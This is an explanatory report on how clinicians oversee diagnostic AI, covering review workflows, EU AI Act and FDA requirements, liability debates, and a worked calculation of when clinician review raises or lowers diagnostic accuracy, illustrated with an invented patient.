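# Clinician oversight of diagnostic AI, and explanations that combine imaging, text and genomic data

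## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in patient data, such as a scan or a laboratory result, and produces a finding, a probability or text that bears on the diagnosis. Hospitals usually keep a clinician in the loop (more broadly, a "human in the loop"), which means that a clinician must review the AI system's output before it affects the patient's care. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes this as an ethical commitment that AI should add to human judgment without replacing it, and that the clinical expert should make the decision and remain accountable for it.

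Case-by-case review is one part of human oversight, which covers everything people do to detect and correct an AI system's failures. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a hospital can assign a reviewer to every case and still have poor oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn in particular against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

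This question now applies to many products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, keeps a public list of those that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 of these (76%) under radiology and 154 under cardiovascular devices, the second-largest group. Radiology's share looks stable, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) gives 1,094 of 1,430 records (76.5%) up to the end of 2025.

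The FDA says that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive and that it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The list also includes whole MRI and ultrasound machines, so it is not a count of programs that offer a diagnosis. Authorisation also does not show that a device helps patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 cleared devices, in which researchers found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

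### From scan to signed report

Mrs Hale, an invented patient aged 66, has had a cough for two months. Her family doctor referred her to hospital and noted in the referral that surgeons removed a bowel cancer four years ago. A chest CT scan shows a 14 mm nodule (a small rounded spot) in her right lung.

The scanner sends the images to the hospital's picture archive (PACS), which passes a copy to the AI software. The software computes a score for each suspicious spot and marks those that score above a threshold. Some products also describe the spots. The company release *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) announced clearance for a program that detects lung nodules between 4 and 30 mm, a range that includes Mrs Hale's nodule. The program measures each nodule's diameter and volume, and describes its texture, its calcium content and whether its edges are spiky.

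Two numbers describe how accurate such marks are. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a nodule and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The software flags 90 of the 100 patients with a nodule and 90 of the 900 without one, so half of the flags are false even though both percentages look high. It also misses ten patients with a nodule, and these errors are probably harder for a reviewer to find because no mark draws attention to them.

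Developers can often raise a model's sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, or the reverse. When SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, adapted an experimental chest X-ray model to its own patients, sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, while specificity fell modestly. After such a change, the reviewer has fewer missed nodules to find but more false alarms to dismiss.

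The screen may show less than the software computed. Gitau gives the example of a bone marrow cell to which a model assigns a 52% probability of being a plasma cell (the cell type that matters in myeloma, a blood cancer) and a 48% probability of being something else. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist cannot tell that the two probabilities were nearly equal.

When the radiologist then opens the scan, the AI results may not all be in one place. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT with a suspected nodule for which one tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score in its own worklist and a third requires a separate login. The tools define "urgent" differently, and their results arrive at different points in the reading. "The clinician reviews the output" can therefore mean several small reviews, some of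 them after the radiologist has formed an opinion.

The radiologist then decides whether to accept the AI's output or override it. An override is any decision to depart from that output. For Mrs Hale, the radiologist might delete the mark because the spot is a blood vessel seen end-on, or add a second nodule that the software missed. An override can be a mistake if the software was right. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Gitau considers it most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, conditions that fit a busy reading room.

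Finally, the radiologist signs the report and it enters Mrs Hale's record. Gitau argues that clinicians should explicitly confirm an AI recommendation, and document that they did so, before it enters the record. Hospitals also have a practical reason to store the original AI output alongside the clinician's decision. If they keep only the signed report, they can't work out later how often the software was wrong or how often the radiologist noticed.

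### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

Mrs Hale's radiologist is in the loop because nothing the software finds enters the diagnosis until she approves it. When a person is on the loop, the system acts by default, and the person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. An insulin pump that adjusts its own doses while a nurse follows the readings works this way, as would software that issued reports on normal X-rays unless a radiologist stopped it. A person over the loop reviews results across hundreds or thousands of patients to check whether the system still performs as it should, rather than following individual cases as they happen.

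Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly differently. Their "real-time" layer covers anyone who can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, so it includes people both in and on the loop. Their "systemic" layer corresponds to work over the loop, such as a clinical safety officer watching for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change). They add a "compliance" layer for people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

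The practical difference is in what each person can see and do. Mrs Hale's radiologist can correct Mrs Hale's report, but she would struggle to notice that the software has begun to miss nodules on scans from one new machine, because she may see only a few such cases a month. Someone with the pooled results could notice it, though too late for the patients already in the data. The remedies also differ. In Gaube and colleagues' examples, a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports the problem to the vendor.

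Being on the loop requires people to watch passively for long periods, and Gaube and colleagues note that humans are poorly suited to this. A hospital that moves its radiologists from approving each case to watching for exceptions saves time but gives them a task that people tend to do less well.

One person can hold several of these positions. A radiologist who corrects a report is acting in the loop. By then telling the safety officer that the same error keeps happening, the radiologist also supplies the evidence that someone over the loop needs.

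### The jobs that diagnostic AI does

How much protection the reviewer offers depends a good deal on what the software does. One common use is to prioritise the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. SimonMed studied more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays from over 200 centres, from before it introduced such a system in 2022 until full integration in 2025. The mean time to a report fell by 83.8% for X-rays that showed a fracture, from about two days to under eight hours. Reports on X-rays without a fracture also became faster. Reordering a queue moves some cases forward at the expense of others, so something else, perhaps staffing or other software, probably improved over the same period. This was the company's own before-and-after comparison, and it cannot separate the AI's effect from other causes.

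Prioritisation also fits awkwardly with the definition of a clinician in the loop. The radiologist still makes every diagnosis, but nobody approves the order of the queue before it takes effect. If the software fails to flag Mrs Hale's scan, she waits longer, and the radiologist discovers the miss only when reading her scan.

In the example above, the software marks findings while the radiologist is looking at the scan. In second reading, the clinician and the software read the case separately, and a disagreement prompts another look. This suits breast screening because several countries already have two radiologists read each mammogram. GE HealthCare (2026) lists "second-reader workflow capabilities" among the breast cancer products it plans to offer more widely outside the United States. The order matters because a radiologist who commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's has something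 to compare it with.

Software can also draft the report. a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that its product for CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis had received European certification. The product detects 182 kinds of finding, and a hospital's reporting system can turn its list of findings into draft text. The company states that the physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. The independent review is important because a draft changes the radiologist's task from writing to editing, and a radiologist who only edits the draft could miss a finding it leaves out.

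The United States is at an earlier stage with AI that drafts radiology reports. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" designations to an Aidoc program that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and to a similar program from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A designation brings priority review but does not permit sale. As of September 2026 Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI, the kind that composes new text or images, and MedTech Dive reported the same.

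Autonomous diagnostic AI is at the far end, and IntuitionLabs names LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, as the first such system. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. No clinician is in the loop for that result, so any oversight has to come from people on or over the loop.

Regulators have started to treat this range as a scale. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices, which does not change policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that one axis of the proposed risk framework runs from information that does not direct any action, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action.

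### Why one reviewer may be unable to check everything

So far the software has used only Mrs Hale's scan. Suppose a doctor takes a tissue sample from the nodule with a needle, and a laboratory reads the tumour's DNA and reports a variant in a gene called KRAS, meaning that the gene's sequence differs from the usual one. The hospital wants to know whether the nodule is a new lung cancer or her old bowel cancer that has spread, since the treatments differ.

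Her file now holds three modalities, or kinds of data: images (the CT scan), text (the referral note) and genomic measurements (the sequencing results). A multimodal model makes one prediction from two or more modalities. Suppose such a model uses all three and gives an 80% probability that this is a new lung cancer.

The radiologist can check part of this. She sees that the nodule has spiky edges, which fits a new lung cancer, and she can read about the earlier bowel cancer in the note. But KRAS variants occur in both lung and bowel cancers, so how far this one should shift the answer depends on exactly which variant it is and what else the laboratory found. Molecular pathologists make that judgement, and most radiologists have no training in it. The FDA's list separates the two fields in a similar way, placing InferRead Lung CT.AI under the Radiology panel and a Geneseeq test that profiles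 tumour DNA under Pathology.

Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The sequencing report is in the file and the radiologist may well have read it, so she meets the first two conditions but fails the third. She has full authority to override the model, but that is of little use if she cannot tell whether its output is wrong. If she agrees with the 80% because the scan looks right, her signature will appear to cover all three inputs, although she has fully checked only one and partly checked another.

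Explanations only partly close the gap. An explanation here is any information the system supplies about why it produced its output, such as a coloured overlay on the part of the scan that raised the score. The radiologist can compare an overlay on the nodule with her own reading. A note that the KRAS variant added ten percentage points shows her that the variant affected the output, but does not help her judge whether it should have.

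The obvious remedy is to add a reviewer, and many hospitals already hold meetings where radiologists, pathologists and oncologists discuss cancer cases together. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often has to be distributed in this way, but in an example from hiring they found that having two designated overseers risked diffusing responsibility, because each could assume the other had checked. Mrs Hale's case adds another difficulty, because even if the radiologist confirmed the reading of the scan and the molecular pathologist confirmed the reading of the variant, the 80% could still be wrong. The model might have given one reading too much weight relative to the other, and neither specialist is trained to check that.

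## What do regulators require, and who answers for errors?

The European Union regulates human oversight of diagnostic AI directly, by placing duties on the company that makes the software and the hospital that uses it. In the United States, the clinician's ability to review a recommendation matters mainly when the FDA decides whether a program is a medical device. Neither system fully settles who should be held responsible if the radiologist and the software get Mrs Hale's scan wrong.

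### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws, including the regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests. AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. AI is also high-risk if it is put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The software that marked Mrs Hale's nodule is high-risk under Annex I.

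The human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

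Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still accept a wrong mark at the end of a long shift. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs she has to correct. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. For the nodule software, a checklist might confirm that the radiologist can delete a mark and that the training material covers automation bias. An experiment could plant wrong marks among the correct ones and measure the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that radiologists correct, which could be low even for a product that passes the checklist.

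The word "effectively" is similarly open to interpretation. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Article 14 does not specify which of these a hospital must achieve. Much will depend on technical standards, which are late, and on the bodies that already assess medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes the AI requirements part of the existing device assessment.

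Article 14 also does not require a clinician to approve every output. It requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a hospital could in principle comply with someone on the loop. It explicitly requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. No comparable rule requires two specialists to check a model that reads both scans and tumour DNA.

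The radiologist also needs to know how the software behaves. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the developer's instructions must contain, including the software's accuracy in testing, the circumstances likely to lower it and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of patients. For the nodule software, this might mean a warning that sensitivity drops on scans from an older type of machine. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, "where applicable", what the system can provide to explain its output. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the output, but it does not prescribe a coloured overlay or any other form of explanation. The instructions go to the hospital, which has to pass the relevant parts on to the radiologist.

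The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a hospital's duties to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Mrs Hale's radiologist is competent to interpret the CT scan but not the KRAS variant, so a hospital that made the radiologist the multimodal model's only overseer would probably fail to meet the competence requirement. It could add a molecular pathologist, because Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their staff, but there would still be no one checking how the model weights the two readings.

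Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use puts patients at risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the developer immediately and then the authorities.

The hospital must also keep any system logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum looks too short for Mrs Hale's case. If the software misses a small nodule, the cancer may only become visible on a scan a year later, and a hospital that kept logs for only six months would by then have deleted the record of what the software marked.

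### When the EU rules apply to diagnostic devices

Most of these duties do not apply to medical devices yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The later date applies to diagnostic devices. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists medical devices among the products with that date. A few devices may fall under both annexes, since Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. Developers of these devices must follow the device assessment, but the Omnibus sets no separate starting date for the overlap, so a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

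Much of the software already in hospitals will stay outside the rules even after August 2028. The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that if one unit was lawfully sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If a developer sells the first copy of its nodule detector in July 2028, a private hospital could install an unchanged copy in 2029 without taking on the Article 26 duties. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, and this deadline may cover many public hospitals.

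The European Commission could also reduce the developer's duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for those products. The articles it may limit include 13 and 14 but not 26, so the hospital would keep its duties even if the developer lost some.

MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, had argued for applying the AI requirements only through the device regulations, and it regretted that industrial AI was exempted while medical devices were not. The question remains open because a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), would make device law the primary framework.

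Developers and hospitals have had to attend to their staff's "AI literacy" since February 2025. The Omnibus softened the wording, so they must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Mrs Hale might want an explanation of her own. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear account of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, however, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which excludes a diagnostic device that is high-risk only through Annex I. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also applies only to Annex III systems, so it does not oblige a hospital to inform Mrs Hale,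 although the hospital will have to inform affected staff before it introduces the nodule software.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may not help the patient either. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably doesn't cover a diagnosis that a radiologist has genuinely reviewed. Patients could therefore have a weaker right to an explanation when a clinician is involved than when the decision is fully automated.

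### The American test for software that is not a device

Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients, from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division between "device" software, which the FDA regulates, and "non-device" software, which is exempt from device regulation.

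*LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists four conditions software must meet to be exempt. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring device. It must work with medical information. It must support a health professional or provide them with recommendations. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

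The nodule detector fails the condition on images. The CITI Program, a training organisation, lists CT, MRI, X-ray, pathology and skin images among those that make software more likely to count as a device. A program has to meet all four conditions to be exempt, so even a perfect explanation of each mark would not exempt the detector. The multimodal model also fails, because one of its inputs is a CT scan. A program might qualify if it read only the referral note and the radiologist's finished report, then suggested a follow-up interval from published guidelines.

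The independent-review condition concerns whether the developer intends the software to make review possible, regardless of whether busy clinicians carry it out. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A clinician could read all of this and still not know whether the recommendation for one patient is wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations of individual outputs would help.

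The FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions in January 2026, releasing new guidance on 6 January and replacing it on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* compares the new approach with the 2022 guidance and finds that the FDA now more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation. A single recommendation could make software simpler to use, but it could also hide near-ties such as the 52% plasma cell.

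The FDA also moved its limit on time-critical software. In 2022 the limit was part of the condition about recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that it is now part of the condition about independent review, because a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when time is short. This placement is more logical, since urgency affects the review more than the advice. National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage of the revised guidance still contains the old rule, perhaps by oversight.

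That move may have little practical effect. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed and that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Developers of emergency department software therefore have little more certainty than before.

Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* reports that the FDA expanded its explanation of what counts as a "signal" or "pattern", as opposed to a single, discrete measurement. This could matter for laboratory data, because software that analyses such a pattern can be a device even if it reads no images. Developers of genomic tools would therefore need to check whether their software does so.

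McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the update as part of a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior FDA review. The clinician's judgement matters more for exempt software, because the clinician's review partly takes the place of the regulator's.

### Who should answer for an error?

Article 26 places oversight duties on the hospital, and Articles 13 and 14 concern how the developer designs and supplies the system. None of these articles gives the individual radiologist a separate legal duty. She can still be sued, because an injured patient's claim would usually depend on negligence or product liability law.

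*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) says that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require approval case by case. The paper argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It also argues that the arrangement rests on the fragile assumption that busy clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

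In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, her override delays the diagnosis and she may be liable.

Liability could distort the doctor's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer does 19, and p is the probability of cancer after she has taken the AI's flag into account. The expected harm is 19p if she skips the biopsy and 1 − p if she orders it, so a biopsy is better for the patient when p is above 1/20, or 5%. If she adds another 19 units to a missed cancer for the threat of a lawsuit, her threshold falls to 1/39, or about 2.6%. At a cancer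 risk of 4%, she would order a biopsy that the patient would be better off without.

The burden also varies between products. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that radiology AI is regulated as a medical device, but hospitals often develop their own emergency department risk scores without regulation, and general-purpose generative AI in primary care is often unregulated too. A doctor who uses an unregulated tool may have to judge its output without any outside assessment of the tool.

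Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend the doctor's accountability in a commentary for the Annals of Internal Medicine. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), but they are concerned about what happens after the diagnosis. If Mrs Hale had severe heart disease, for instance, an operation that guidelines recommend for most patients with her cancer might be too dangerous. Parsons and Rodman argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that somebody has to answer for that decision.

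They also think accountability improves the decision, because a doctor who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. This is plausible, but the thyroid example suggests that accountability can also lead the doctor to protect herself.

The BMJ and Annals arguments are largely compatible. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to answer for treatment decisions, but consider that accountability real only if doctors still reason about those decisions. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making doctors guarantee the software. Mrs Hale's surgeon could reasonably answer for recommending an operation without answering for a hidden fault in the model. The thyroid case is harder because the biopsy decision depends largely on whether the doctor believes the flag.

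Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would rely on individual clinicians much less. In an interview with Michigan Law about his article in the Emory Law Journal, he argues that clinicians are often not very good at catching AI errors, because they lack time, they tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, and many trained before such tools existed. They may also be unavailable. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check each answer, it brings little benefit to a place without one.

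Price therefore wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, including in settings with little medical expertise, and wants experts to audit random samples once a product is in use. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument. He cites, for example, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment.

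The same example shows a problem with Price's proposal. A test before sale could miss a failure that appears only at certain hospitals, so the later audits would have to catch it, and small random samples can easily miss a local problem. Suppose that software gives wrong results on 20% of scans from one machine and on no others, and that this machine produces 5% of a hospital's scans. The overall error rate is 1%, and a random audit of 100 scans has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Auditing 20 scans from that machine would miss the problem only about 1% of the time, but someone has to think of sorting the scans by machine. Price notes that many smaller or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI locally.

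Price wants hospitals to define clinicians' role for as long as they remain in the loop. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy, and a clinician may be well placed to do only one of them. In Mrs Hale's case, the hospital could record that the radiologist answers for her reading of the CT scan, while a named safety lead answers for monitoring the multimodal model. This record would make clear what the radiologist's signature covers, though it would not bind a court.

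## When does a clinician's review make the diagnosis more accurate?

Price argues against relying on individual clinicians because they miss some of the AI's errors. Clinicians can also replace a correct AI output with a wrong answer. Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber these new errors, which depends on how accurate the software is without review.

### The break-even condition

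Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and c the catch rate. Let f be the false override rate, which is the share of correct AI outputs that the clinician replaces with a wrong answer. Without review, the diagnosis is right in 1 − e of cases. With review, the right diagnoses consist of the correct outputs that the clinician keeps, (1 − e)(1 − f), and the wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, ec:

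accuracy after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

Subtracting 1 − e gives the change in accuracy, ec − (1 − e)f, so review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. An override counts towards c only if the final diagnosis is right. If the software calls a cancer a scar and the radiologist changes this to an infection, the override doesn't count because the diagnosis is still wrong.

Suppose that a radiologist reviews the software's output on 1,000 scans. The table gives three invented versions of this review.

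| AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | False override rate (f) | Errors corrected | New errors | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 90% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 8 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 98% | 96.8% |

The radiologist is equally skilled in the first and last rows. Her review makes the weaker software's diagnoses more accurate and the stronger software's less accurate, because the stronger software leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that she might wrongly change.

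The condition is equivalent to c/f > (1 − e)/e. The catch rate must be more than 9 times the false override rate if the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and more than 49 times if it is wrong in 2%. This radiologist's catch rate is 20 times her false override rate, so her review improves accuracy only when the AI's error rate is above f/(c + f), or about 4.8%.

To improve the stronger software while still overriding 2% of its correct outputs, she would have to catch more than 98% of its errors. If she still caught only 40% of its errors, she would have to override less than about 0.8% of its correct outputs. As software improves, it becomes more important for reviewers to leave correct outputs alone.

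### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but some do far more harm than others. In the earlier thyroid example, a missed cancer did 19 units of harm and an unnecessary biopsy did 1. Suppose the eight errors corrected in the last row were all missed cancers and the 20 new errors all led to unnecessary biopsies. The review would prevent 152 units of harm and cause about 20, so it would be worthwhile even though accuracy fell. If the radiologist instead dismissed real cancers while correcting false alarms, judging the review by accuracy alone would understate its harm.

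The effect of review also differs between easy and hard cases, which the averages don't show. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 scans are hard, and that the software is wrong on 30 of these but on only 8 of the 800 easy ones. A radiologist who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs gains about 12 correct diagnoses on the hard scans and loses about 12 on the easy ones. Reviewing every scan therefore barely changes the total, while reviewing only the hard ones adds about 12 correct diagnoses. This is the reasoning behind deferral, a rule by which the AI system passes certain cases to a clinician.

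The rates c and f may also change when the software is updated. If a new version no longer makes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will probably be harder to catch. A radiologist who learns that the software is reliable may override it less often, which would lower both rates. A hospital therefore can't assume that the rates it measured with the old version apply to the new one.

Finally, the clinician may know something that the AI doesn't. If Mrs Hale had a scan at another hospital three years ago and the nodule was already there at the same size, a fast-growing cancer would be much less likely. A radiologist with that scan could correct an error that nobody could detect from the new scan alone. Experiments that give the clinician and the AI identical information remove this advantage, so they may underestimate how much review improves accuracy in practice.

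### Do clinicians and AI get the same cases wrong?

A clinician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software and a radiologist reading alone are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. If they are wrong on the same 100 scans, she has little chance of correcting the software. If they are wrong on 100 different scans, she could in principle correct every software error. If their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on about ten scans by chance, leaving about 90 software errors that she could correct.

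The overlap therefore sets a rough upper limit on the catch rate. The radiologist may exceed it if an implausible AI output prompts her to look more closely and she notices something she would have missed alone. More often she will fall short of it, because when she disagrees with the software, she still has to work out which of them is right.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often physicians and AI models missed the same diagnoses in 2,133 written cases. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large, and each could list five possible diagnoses. They left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and in those cases an individual physician listed it only 30% to 38% of the time.

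A single physician had the correct diagnosis in about a third of the cases that the models missed, compared with about 51% of all cases, so some cases are probably hard for everyone. Groups of five physicians had the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that the models missed. A weighted vote between one physician and one model was more accurate than either alone. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so adding a second model would probably be a weaker check than adding a physician of similar accuracy.

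Zöller and colleagues combined the physicians' and models' answers statistically, so no physician saw a model's answer or had to decide whether to change her own. Studies of imaging software often do something similar. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, a study of hip fractures in which the bone has not shifted, the radiologist and the software together missed only two of 197 fractures under a theoretical rule that counts a fracture as found if either of them found it.

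*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, on software that detects bleeding in the brain, states the assumption behind such figures, which is that the physician accepts every correct additional flag and rejects every false alarm. It describes its own combined results, which rest on this assumption, as an idealised upper bound.

Results from routine care in Moscow came close to that ideal. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 head CT scans from 67 hospitals that used one of three commercial products (CELSUS, NTechMed CT Brain or Third Opinion CT Brain). The software alone was right on 90.1% of scans, and radiologists who could see its results were right on 99.5%.

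According to the published counts, the software was wrong on 338 scans (45 missed bleeds and 293 false alarms), and the radiologists got all of those right. They were wrong on 16 of the 3,071 scans that the software got right. These counts give e = 9.9%, c = 100% and f = 0.5%, and inserting them into the formula gives the same 99.5%.

The 100% catch rate is probably an overestimate. The two experts who decided the correct answers could see both the radiologists' reports and the AI results, so they may have tended to side with their colleagues. Using the software was also optional, so some radiologists may have avoided its errors simply by not looking at its results. That may also explain why they missed 12 bleeds that it had flagged, or they may have grown used to false alarms, since more than a fifth of its flags were wrong. The study had no group of radiologists working without AI, so it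 cannot show how much the software contributed to their accuracy.

A clinician and an AI can also agree on a wrong answer. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, radiologists and a model agreed on how far the tumour had grown in 35 of 46 patients, but the agreed answer was wrong in two of those 35. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but review is least likely to catch this kind of error because no disagreement prompts the reviewer to look again.

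### What happened when researchers compared clinicians, AI and both

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone. That comparison is reasonable if a physician will make the decision anyway and the hospital is considering whether to buy the software. The break-even condition instead compares the AI with review to the AI without it. The same experiment can show that physicians are more accurate with AI than alone and that their review makes the AI's diagnoses less accurate.

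*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

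These percentages are based on points that graders awarded for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. They are not shares of correct diagnoses, so they can't be converted into c and f. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also uneven, because the researchers refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians wrote their own.

Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation for why the physicians failed to match the model. The physicians may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

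The result also did not hold for every task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

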